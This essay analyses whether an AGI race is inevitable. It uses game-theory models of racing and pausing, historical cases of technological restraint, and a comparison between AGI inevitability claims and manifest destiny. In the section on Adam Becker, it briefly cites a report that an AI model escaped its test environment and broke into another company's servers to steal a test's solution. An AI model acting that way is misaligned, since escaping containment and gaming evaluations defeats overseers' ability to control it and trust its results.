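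Now suppose that racing can lead to a loss of control, which lowers both states' payoffs by 20 even if only one of them raced. The chance of this is p = 0.3 if one state races and q = 0.4 if both do. If only one state races, its expected payoff is 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4, and the other state's is 0 − 0.3 × 20 = −6. If both race, each state's expected payoff is 3 − 0.4 × 20 = −5.

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
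|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 6 | −6 |
| **Race** | 4 | −5 |

Each state's best choice is now to do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds, holding yields 6 and racing yields 4, while if the rival races, holding yields −6 and racing yields −5. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

If a state thinks its rival will race with probability r, holding has an average payoff of 6(1 − r) − 6r = 6 − 12r, and racing has an average payoff of 4(1 − r) − 5r = 4 − 9r. Racing has the higher average only if 4 − 9r > 6 − 12r, which simplifies to r > 2/3. A state should therefore race only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race.

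In the prisoner's dilemma, a government's beliefs about its rival's intentions don't affect its choice. An official who says "they will build it if we don't" may be right, but his government would race even if it were sure that the rival would hold. In the assurance game, those beliefs can determine the choice. A government that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to race should hold, but if advisers persuade it that the figure is 80 per cent, it should race. If the rival's advisers are equally persuasive, both governments race and the predictions come true because they were believed, just as the bank in Merton's example failed because its depositors believed it would.

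A story about the prize, by contrast, can determine which game officials believe they are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 10 because the winner gains a large advantage. If it were worth only 5, a state would do better to hold whenever its rival held, even with no danger of losing control. So someone who convinces a government that the winner will dominate the world can create a prisoner's dilemma without saying anything about the rival's plans.

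### What the formal models add

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the founding model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, competing teams can move faster by skimping on safety. They skimp more when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind can see what it would gain, and this makes a catastrophe more likely. The model assumes that a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race to an enemy, so taking risks looks more attractive than it would to anyone who considers extinction much worse than defeat.

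Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), argue that the superpowers face a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game). They think a race would greatly increase the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. If AGI appears to offer a more decisive advantage, a state that is losing the race has more reason to attack before its rival gets it. Someone who believes that AGI would bring world domination cannot simply add the value of domination to the case for racing, because the prospect of domination also raises the risk of war.

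*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In the model, winning safely is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control, which can be greater than 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Technological uncertainty is represented by σ (sigma), and when it is small, a small lead or a short sprint is nearly enough to settle who wins.

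A state will pause, provided its rival also pauses, if

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1,

where P is its chance of winning when both states make the same choice. For two evenly matched states P is 0.5. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1 the right-hand side comes to about 1.6, so each state will join a pause if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state would pause even while its rival raced.

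| Evenly matched states | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

With the values in the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these values they are in an assurance game, where either a joint pause or a joint race can be stable. Many people would put human extinction far above 8.9, but a government that expects defeat to mean its own destruction might put it much lower.

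States behave differently when one is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If C is 2, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win without taking risks. The state that is behind would race even if the leader paused, unless C were about 3.6 or higher. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". A leader that pauses might therefore tempt its rival to race. This is a more serious problem for advocates of a pause than the usual complaint that both sides are greedy.

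A state that "pauses" in these formulas still develops superintelligence, but with perfect safety. One of the two states always wins, even when both pause, because the probabilities of winning and losing add up to 1. The model therefore shows that self-interested states may prefer careful development to reckless development, but it gives little evidence about whether they would give up superintelligence for good.

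Roussel and colleagues also conclude that being certain superintelligence can be built encourages racing. If so, an inevitability narrative could be dangerous even without mentioning a rival. But someone always builds superintelligence in their model, so σ does not measure the chance that it is impossible. A higher σ means that sprinting does less to improve a state's chance of winning. Their formulas therefore support the more modest claim that states have less reason to sprint when sprinting makes less difference.

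They argue that governments increasingly see losing control as harmful, citing open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. The declaration and the institutes show that officials took the danger seriously enough to talk about it and to pay for some testing. But a government gives up much less by founding a safety institute than by giving up a lead in AI, so founding one is weak evidence that it would join a pause.

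Critics of a pause often consider only the case in which the rival keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Holding while the rival races is the worst outcome in both of the worked games, but the warning doesn't apply to an agreement under which both sides hold.

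### Why restraint could still fail

Governments may think the danger is small. With the numbers used earlier, racing alone beats joint restraint whenever 10 − 20p is greater than 6, which means p is below 0.2. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent. At that level, a state would prefer joint restraint to racing alone only if the loss were more than 80, instead of 20. Someone who accepts a low probability can still favour restraint, but only if they think the catastrophe would be enormously worse than anything a rival might do.

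The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one believes the figures of 0.3 and 0.4, while the other thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1 if one state races and 0.2 if both do. The more optimistic government will race whatever the other does. The more worried government, knowing this, will race as well, because it expects −5 from racing and −6 from holding back. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start a race that the other regards as a disaster. Borretti answers that if Western governments can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, China's can too. He may be right, but an agreement requires that both governments actually understand this and that each knows the other does.

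Cheating is another difficulty, though it works differently in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by secretly breaking an agreement, since it gets 10 instead of 6. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the rival to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 10 − 7d on average, which is less than 6 if d is more than 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Inspection could therefore make restraint worthwhile even without any fear of catastrophe, as long as the rival can catch up once the cheating is detected. If a head start of a few months decides the race, the rival will not be able to catch up.

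In the assurance game, a state that breaks a working agreement makes itself worse off, getting 4 instead of 6. Inspectors are still useful because they let each side see that the other is keeping its word. But an inspector who reports exactly how close a rival is to superintelligence may provoke the corner-cutting that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described. A good inspection system would therefore confirm that a state has stopped without revealing how far it had got.

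The number of competitors matters too, but so does whether one government can regulate them all. If five American companies are racing one another, Congress can impose the same limit on all of them, and none has to trust the others. No government has that power over other states, so competition is a much weaker excuse for a country's companies than for the country itself.

Each additional competitor makes it harder for a state to be confident that no other will race. Suppose a state suffers the same harm whether one rival races or several do, and that the rivals decide independently. It should still race if it thinks the chance that at least one of them will race is above two-thirds. That chance reaches two-thirds when each of two rivals is about 42 per cent likely to race, or when each of five is about 20 per cent likely to. Roussel and colleagues model two states because, they argue, superintelligence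 would require an immense concentration of computers and talent. If that concentration declines, more states will have to sign an agreement and each will need more confidence in the others, so governments that want restraint have a reason to seek it while few states are able to race.

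## Have technologies that seemed unstoppable been held back?

In 1998 Andy Grove, of the chip maker Intel, said that "whatever can be done, will be done". *The myth of technological inevitability* (Karpf, 2024) quotes and disputes this claim. If Grove meant it as a law of history, one clear exception refutes it. There are several, but the technologies were held back for very different lengths of time, and hardly anyone badly wanted some of them.

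### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. Several laboratories planned to do this with *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In July 1974 eleven scientists published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The scientists admitted that the danger was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile research.

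Paul Berg, who led the group, wrote thirty years later that everyone observed the pause. His letter had not provided for inspections, so the evidence for this is largely the scientists' own word, though anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the research under strict rules, despite some loud objections.

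The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. The rules required airlocks and exit showers for the most dangerous work. Some experiments had to use weakened bacteria, of which about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold the money.

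The full halt lasted about seven months and slowed the field only briefly. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg reports that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The episode is a better precedent for pausing a technology than for giving one up. Berg doubted that the same method would work for later disputes. In 1974 the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves, before people had taken fixed positions, whereas later controversies often involved economic self-interest or irreconcilable moral views.

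### The American supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner in 1963. The Soviet Union was also building one, as were Britain and France together. In his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, President Nixon defended the American project by calling it "a mark of America's greatness" to maintain technological leadership. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, the project survived technical setbacks and hostile government reviews under three presidents before public opposition stopped it.

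Opponents of the American supersonic airliner objected to its noise, its cost and the possible damage to the upper atmosphere. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against spending another $134 million on two prototypes, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST* (1971). *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper article from that month, put the money already spent at about $860 million and the final bill at $1,100 million. Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers, according to the history website HistoryLink.

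Britain, France and the Soviet Union kept developing supersonic airliners after the United States dropped out, so anyone who had said "if we don't build it, someone else will" was right. But Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 both failed commercially, and the United States lost little by dropping out. A government can safely let a rival build a technology first when the advantage is small, but some people believe the advantage from AGI would be decisive.

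In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also banned civil supersonic flight over land, to protect people from sonic booms. In July 2026 it proposed lifting the ban, arguing that new ways of flying keep the boom from reaching the ground, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). The ban had by then lasted more than fifty years, and the FAA moved to end it when it thought engineers had solved the problem, which makes it a good model for people who want AGI delayed until it is safe.

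### Cloned and edited children

The physicist Richard Seed announced in 1998 that he would clone a human being. "Cloning is inevitable," he wrote. "If I don't do it, someone else will." Researchers in Edinburgh had cloned Dolly the sheep two years earlier, and President Clinton had responded by barring federal money for human cloning research. Governments elsewhere took similar steps. WIRED predicted on its February 2001 cover that someone would clone a human within twelve months. The president of Infigen, a cloning company, told the magazine that it was "too bloody easy" and that somebody was surely doing it already.

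Forecasters predicted that someone would clone a person, but nobody has shown that they did. Karpf argues that the forecasters imagined a lone genius, when the work would have taken a team willing to deceive its university's ethics board and risk their careers. Dolly the sheep had taken 277 attempts, and private investors rarely pay for science that uncertain. His explanation is persuasive, but weak demand may have mattered just as much. Few people want a copy of themselves, and biologists had more useful things to do, so society lost very little by banning human cloning.

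Restraint partly failed with heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. Scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to try this in a pregnancy. But in November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later added a specific offence for this to its criminal law.

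The prohibition on heritable genome editing failed to stop the first person determined to break it, but his example did not start a rush of imitators. Whether that counts as success depends on how much harm one violation can do. He endangered a few children and gravely wronged their families, but most of the harms people fear from heritable editing would require thousands of clinics. A rule against AGI, however, might fail completely if it were broken once.

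### A treaty that a superpower broke

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal and military planners doubted that germs were of much use in battle. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it did not provide for routine inspections.

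The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States that year, later said he had long believed that the Americans were cheating too.

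This was a much worse failure than He's experiment, because the violator was a superpower that kept violating the treaty for almost two decades. The treaty still had some value, since most states never built such weapons and those that did had to hide them. But under an AGI agreement without inspections, each government would have to guess whether the other was complying, and the Soviet case suggests that officials may guess in whatever way justifies continuing their own work.

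### Experiments in dimming the sun

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2023, Rick Korzekwa wrote the essay *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He estimates that solar geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, and writes that climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented the necessary research, even at small scales. For example, a Harvard team planned to test a balloon and its instruments over northern Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and the flight never took place. Harvard ended the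 project in 2024.

Korzekwa points out that critics of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, but they oppose the experiments that might show this. He is not surprised that no country has used the technology yet, since it would act within months or years and the damage from warming is not yet very great. So far, opponents have held back research into a technology that no government urgently needs. Their opposition has not been tested against a large country that has suffered several disastrous heatwaves and decided it can't wait.

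A taboo among scientists can also end suddenly. Geoengineering was a disreputable subject until a prominent researcher took it up in 2006, and within two years the number of papers about it had increased more than twentyfold.

### How researchers chose the cases

Two projects have collected examples of restraint. For one, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew up a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases and described some of them in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog. His examples include a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. He also includes an AI case from the early 1990s, when the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved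 the money to more practical computing.

The 160 cases on the list are very different. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, not because anyone chose restraint. For centuries nobody pursued mechanised sawmills in England because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. This parallels Merton's bank, since a false belief was enough to hold the technology back. Only some of the cases can involve people who saw a large gain and declined it because of the danger. Maas himself finds that moral concerns, treaty commitments or public pressure really drove the decision in "a few cases".

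AI Impacts uses a narrower definition, under which people must have given up a technology they could have expected to gain a great deal from because of harms that would not directly affect them. By that standard, the recombinant DNA pause is a doubtful case, because laboratory workers would probably have been the first to fall ill. AI Impacts says in *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* that its researchers find possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose a promising one to investigate.

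Both projects therefore searched for successes. Their lists can show that restraint happens but not how often, because nobody has counted the dangerous and tempting technologies that people went ahead and built. Maas's 160 cases could be 160 out of 200 or 160 out of 20,000. He argues that the true number of successes is probably higher than the record suggests, because the weapons that armies used are well known and the ones they rejected are not. He adds that people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He is right on both points, but they show only that the list of successes is incomplete, and the number of failures is still unknown.

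By 2023 AI Impacts had investigated three cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. These cases show that restraint can lead to large losses. Korzekwa reports that safety rules raised the cost of building nuclear plants in the United States tenfold, and that countries that limited nuclear power sometimes lost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Challenge trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month earlier. The vaccine companies completed conventional trials first, and many thousands of people may have died because of the delay.

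These figures are rough estimates of what society lost, not what any decision-maker gave up. Pfizer, for example, would not have earned a trillion dollars by releasing its vaccine a month sooner. Korzekwa considers this difference the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show people resisting a strong temptation. He also thinks regulators have lopsided incentives, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. That helps explain how an ethics board can turn down an enormous public benefit, but it is little help in predicting whether a company would turn down an enormous private one.

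### Lovely's case that AGI is optional

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the best-known recent argument from this history in a 2025 essay for the Guardian. He wrote that technology results from "deliberate human choices" that powerful forces influence but do not dictate. People have redirected those forces before, he argued, so no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI".

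He developed the argument in a 2026 book, also called *Obsolete*. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post introducing the book, he concedes that the unprecedented resources going into AGI are the best reason to think it will arrive. He says he had to convince himself that anyone could stop it. Growing public concern about AI persuaded him, as did the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, which he credits with changing President Reagan's mind about arms control. He now calls stopping AGI "ambitious, but eminently achievable".

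The Freeze is a good example of public pressure on a government that seemed committed to a race. It is less useful as a precedent for stopping an invention, because both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and kept thousands of them. Lovely is also a campaigner who sits on the board of a group that organises against AI. His general claim is still correct, since a single sound counterexample is enough to establish it, but the past cases don't provide the much stronger evidence required for "eminently achievable".

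For most of the time he was writing the book, Lovely mainly recommended that governments build a "pause button", but he came to see this as inadequate. He explained why in *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a post from the summer of 2026. By then, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like the 1974 letter, the statement was a warning from people doing the work. But Berg and his co-signatories agreed to put off their own experiments at once, while the employees ended by calling on governments to develop a way to slow down later.

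### How far the cases resemble AGI

People have held back technologies that were feasible or nearly so, sometimes for decades and sometimes after experts had declared them unstoppable. This record refutes Grove, but not the weaker claim that important technologies arrive eventually. The essay *Are Technologies Inevitable?* argues that policy can greatly change the timing, order and details of inventions, but that the major kinds of technology will probably appear sooner or later. Thirty years without a human clone is compatible with that view, and so is DARPA's decision to abandon thinking machines, since other people returned to the project.

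The record does not suggest that AGI would be easy to stop, either. Maas lists three features that seem to have helped restraint: a long development with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. The Senate could end the supersonic airliner by refusing one payment, and the NIH could discipline geneticists because it funded them. AI companies raise private money and sell each generation of their systems while they build the next, so a government would have to prohibit the work, not just stop paying for it.

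AI also has far more uses than any of the technologies in these cases. A ban on cloning affected a few would-be parents, but a strict limit on general AI could affect programmers, hospitals and armies, all of whom would have a reason to lobby against it. A narrower ban that left existing systems alone would face less opposition, but regulators would have to be able to distinguish dangerous AI from ordinary AI. Scientists' disapproval is also likely to have less effect. The taboo on geoengineering worked while the field was tiny, but Korzekwa notes that many researchers have already invested their careers in AI.

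A finished AI model is also easy to copy. Someone who stole a model's files would need only enough computers to run it, whereas someone who stole the plans for Concorde would still have needed an aircraft factory. Restraint would therefore have to begin before anyone trained the dangerous system. At that stage AI looks more like nuclear power, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI continues to need large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. Inspectors could then count that equipment. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for, because a laboratory for germ warfare can look much like one for vaccines. But he warns that a data centre training a dangerous model may also be hard to tell apart from one updating a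 search engine.

Nuclear power also shows how limits on using a technology can slow its development. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity made new plants cheaper by a steady proportion. Then opposition and regulation reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Korzekwa is unsure whether this would happen with AI, because a company might make a model much more capable while barely releasing it. The company would still lose income from customers, which matters more to a start-up than to a company with a profitable search engine.

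The most important difference between nuclear power and AI may be how many violations the world can tolerate. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a policy that prevents half of the plants prevents about half the harm. If a single superintelligent system could escape control and endanger everyone, preventing half of such systems might achieve almost nothing. Korzekwa argues that limits like those on nuclear power would then be too weak, even if governments copied them well.

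## Is manifest destiny a fair comparison?

Some critics now use the phrase "manifest destiny" for the ambitions of AI companies. The phrase refers to the belief, held by many Americans in the 1840s, that the United States was plainly meant to spread across North America. Much of what they predicted came true. By contrast, people gave up human cloning and the American supersonic airliner, even though others had said that nobody could stop either one.

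### What the slogan claimed

The phrase "manifest destiny" comes from two articles of 1845, which Dickinson College's *Manifest Destiny* (2019) quotes. "Annexation", an unsigned essay in the July–August issue of the Democratic Review, urged Americans to stop opposing the annexation of Texas, a republic that had broken away from Mexico in 1836. It accused Britain and France of obstructing "our manifest destiny to overspread the continent allotted by Providence". In December, an article in the New York Morning News used the phrase to claim Oregon, which Britain also wanted.

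Most historians credit both articles to the editor John L. O'Sullivan. In a 1999 dissertation, Hudson attributed the essay to the journalist Jane McManus Storm, later known as Jane Cazneau. Hudson relied partly on a word processor's grammar checker, and a reviewer in Texas Observer's *Manifest Destiny* found her own reading of the two writers more convincing than the program's results. According to Ackermann's *Jane McManus Storms vs. John L. O'Sullivan*, O'Sullivan's biographer, Robert Sampson, doubted that software built for late twentieth-century prose could identify a writer of the 1840s.

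The answer bears on motive, because Cazneau's father helped found the Galveston Bay and Texas Land Company. *Thoughts on the proposed annexation of Texas to the United States*, a pamphlet of the period, listed that company among the "bubble companies of the day" and expressed suspicion that many supporters of annexation held doubtful land titles. If Hudson is right, the person who called annexation inevitable came from a family that had speculated in Texan land.

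The essay, which Teaching American History's *Annexation* reprints almost in full, rests on population growth as well as on Providence. Its author expected 250 or 300 million Americans by 1945. The country had about 20 million people in 1845, so even the lower figure required growth of about 2.6 per cent a year for a century. Actual growth was just under 2 per cent, and the population in 1945 was 139.9 million. (The author was also counting on a larger country, since he or she expected Canada to join.)

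The author also predicted that American settlers would fill California and make it independent of Mexico "without agency of our government". A passage in O'Sullivan's *Manifest Destiny*, a shorter reprint that credits him, describes Texas as having joined the Union in "inevitable fulfilment of the general law which is rolling our population westward". Yet the author complained that American diplomats had blundered, and thought that better ones might already have obtained California. Someone who believed that a law of nature was causing the expansion would have had less reason to complain about diplomats.

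This argument largely ignored the people already living on the continent. "Annexation" dismissed Mexico as too feeble to govern California and described the settlers' homes as "conquered from the wilderness". California had a large Indigenous population, which fell from about 150,000 to about 30,000 in the quarter-century after the American conquest, through disease, hunger and killing. The scholar Myra Jehlen, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Manifest Destiny*, calls the conquest of America "a contest, a collision". "Annexation" also denied that slavery had anything to do with Texas, although the new Texas constitution protected slavery, and expressed the hope that Black Americans would eventually leave the country.

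### Did the slogan drive expansion?

The slogan can't have caused the annexation of Texas, because Congress voted for annexation before the slogan appeared. The Senate rejected an annexation treaty by 35 votes to 16 in June 1844. In November James K. Polk, a Democrat who favoured annexation, won the presidential election, and in February 1845 the Senate approved annexation by 27 to 25. "Annexation" appeared about five months later. By then the London Times had warned that the Americans would seek the Pacific coast next, as Morrison recounts in *Manifest Destiny*.

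But the belief behind the slogan was older. Early in the century, John Quincy Adams had said that God and nature destined the United States to fill the continent (he later opposed annexing Texas, which he saw as a plot to spread slavery). Morrison also quotes a private letter of May 1844, in which a Virginian complained that many people seemed to think the country's "very salvation" depended on annexing Texas immediately. The Virginian was a Whig, and most Whigs opposed annexation, so he had no reason to exaggerate its appeal. But people who were certain of getting Texas would not have felt such urgency.

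The result was not certain either. Polk carried New York by about 5,000 votes and would have lost the presidency without it. His Whig opponent, Henry Clay, was against annexing Texas. If a few thousand New Yorkers had voted differently, Texas would probably have joined later, if at all, and the war with Mexico might never have happened.

Polk treated Britain and Mexico very differently in pursuing manifest destiny. The Morning News had claimed the whole of Oregon, but in June 1846 he agreed to divide it with Britain, which had the world's strongest navy. Mexico was much weaker. Rather than wait for settlers to take California "without agency of our government", Polk pressed Mexico to give up California and New Mexico, sent troops to the Rio Grande, and asked Congress to recognise a state of war after a skirmish there in April 1846. The difference in power between Britain and Mexico explains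 his choices better than Providence does, since Providence had supposedly allotted the Americans both territories.

Historians disagree about how much the idea mattered. Albert Weinberg's *Manifest Destiny* (1935) lists the many justifications expansionists gave, including geography, natural right and the better use of the soil. The length of the list suggests that they often wanted the land first and looked for reasons afterwards. Morrison cites a speech from Weinberg's book in which a delegate to New Jersey's 1844 Democratic convention compared the country to a young buffalo that needed Oregon for summer shade and Texas for winter pasture. The delegate openly justified expansion by appetite and did not claim that Mexico had wronged the United States.

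Frederick Merk (1963) thought that manifest destiny had been "slight in support" from the beginning and did not express the national spirit. More recently, Daniel Walker Howe has written that American imperialism "did not represent an American consensus". Morrison gives the idea more weight, calling it a "powerful, if often disingenuous" argument and tracing its appeal to a desire for land. Soil was wearing out in the East, land was cheap in the West, and Democrats believed that a nation of independent farmers needed room. The close votes of 1844 and 1845 suggest that Merk underrated how many people favored expansion, but they support his view that manifest destiny did not express the national spirit.

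The Whigs did not consider the matter settled. In January 1846 Representative Robert Winthrop of Massachusetts introduced the phrase in Congress to mock it, saying that nobody would admit such a right in any nation "except the universal Yankee nation", and his speech helped make it famous. Senator Daniel Webster thought it impudent for "poor worms of earth" to claim to know God's purposes. Both houses voted overwhelmingly for war in May 1846, but in January 1848 a narrow majority of the House declared that Polk had begun it unnecessarily and unconstitutionally. Some opponents had racist reasons, and told Congress that Mexicans belonged to "mongrel races" unfit to share in American government.

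The 1850s provide the best test of what the slogan could do by itself. Expansionists talked of destiny as confidently as before, but the United States gained only a strip of desert for a southern railway that decade. In 1854 three American diplomats declared that Cuba belonged "naturally" to the United States, and proposed paying Spain up to $120 million for it or, if Spain refused, taking it by force. In 1859 President Buchanan's administration asked Congress for $30 million towards buying the island. The United States never annexed it. By then Northerners suspected that any new territory would become slave territory, and the alliance that had supported expansion in the 1840s had broken up.

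So the slogan mostly justified an expansion that demand for land, party advantage and a weak neighbour had already started. It may still have helped keep the expansionists united. Secretary of State John C. Calhoun had defended annexation as a protection for slavery, which offended many Northerners. Talk of a national destiny gave Northern Democrats a reason to support the same measure without mentioning slavery. That could have mattered in a close vote, but nobody has shown how many votes it changed.

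### The phrase returns

President Trump revived the phrase in his January 2025 inaugural address but applied it to space. According to SBS News' *'Only two genders', stars and stripes on Mars*, he promised to "pursue our manifest destiny into the stars" by sending American astronauts to Mars. The Daily Signal reported that Elon Musk, the owner of SpaceX, stood and applauded. Musk also owns an AI company, but Trump didn't mention AGI in that sentence, and critics shouldn't quote it as if he had.

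Critics are the ones who make the comparison explicitly. The subtitle of Gorcenski's essay *Making God* refers to the "millenarianism and manifest destiny of AI and techno-futurism". Millenarianism is the belief that a perfect age is about to begin. She starts with medieval monks, whose communities first saw technology as unrelated to salvation and later came to think that God wanted people to master nature. Her history helps to explain the appeal to Providence, but it is less clearly relevant to the seizure of land.

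The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres described something similar in 2024 when they traced the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recounts. These include transhumanism, which aims to redesign human beings, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by selective breeding, and that their promise of utopia is used to excuse harm in the present. The argument from ancestry is weak, because a belief with disreputable origins can still be true, and an engineer can work on AGI without holding any of the seven. Gebru and Torres are more convincing when they argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that engineers should build systems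 with a defined purpose.

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, published *More Everything Forever* in 2025. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that technology billionaires think AI will inevitably become superintelligent and take everyone to "an interstellar paradise". He said this belief gives them "moral absolution", because legal and ethical limits seem unimportant beside such a future. He also attacked the assumption that growth can continue forever. If energy use keeps rising by 3 per cent a year, he said, people will need all the energy available on Earth within a couple of hundred years, and all the sun's output about a thousand years after that. "Annexation" made the same kind of mistake about population growth, on a smaller scale.

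Becker does not think most of these people are lying. He told Duran in the interview *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy* that the money to be made from believing in AGI makes sincere belief more likely, because people more easily accept ideas that benefit them. That seems right, and it would apply equally to land speculators in Texas in 1845. He is less reliable about the technology. He described current systems as "automatic text and image generation engines", but Hindustan Times' *AI wars* reported that by July 2026 an OpenAI model had escaped its testing environment and broken into another company's servers to steal the solution to a test.

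*AI wars*, an opinion piece, doesn't use the phrase "manifest destiny" but comes close to welcoming the comparison. It calls America's willingness to "forge ahead" crucial to "the democratic experiment", much as the Morning News appealed to "the great experiment of Liberty" to justify taking Oregon. But it also expects the government to regulate the most capable AI and perhaps take control of it, so it is defending a national choice rather than a fate. Richard Sutton and the effective accelerationists are more willing to celebrate a destiny, but they mean the destiny of the universe, and an American conquest would be a small part of that.

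### Land and inventions

The comparison fits best where people describe a choice as a law. "Annexation" attributes several narrow votes to a "general law" of population. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), a critic complains that the technology industry now presents technical progress as "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature". In both cases the claim implies that opposition is futile. "Annexation" begins by advising opponents to "acquiesce with decent grace in the inevitable and the irrevocable".

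Claims that AGI is inevitable also resemble manifest destiny in their use of foreign rivals. The phrase "manifest destiny" first appeared in a complaint that Britain and France were trying to block American expansion. Expansion was not inevitable if two foreign governments could stop it, but the threat was useful because it made opposition at home look like help for the enemy. People who say that AGI is certain, and that China will win unless America hurries, combine inevitability with a foreign threat in the same way.

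The comparison also fits on consent. Mexicans and Indigenous people had no vote in the election of 1844, and most of the world has no vote in the countries where companies are building AGI. The Prospect article reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. If he is even roughly right, the companies are exposing billions of people to a danger they never agreed to. An important difference is that this danger also falls on the people building AGI, whereas Polk could take California without endangering everyone in Washington.

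The greatest difference is that O'Sullivan was writing about land that everyone knew existed. People in 1845 argued about who should own Texas and whether slavery should be allowed there. Believers in AGI could be wrong about whether it is possible, because nobody has yet shown that a system meeting the more demanding definitions can be built. Even if one is built, it may not do what its builders promised.

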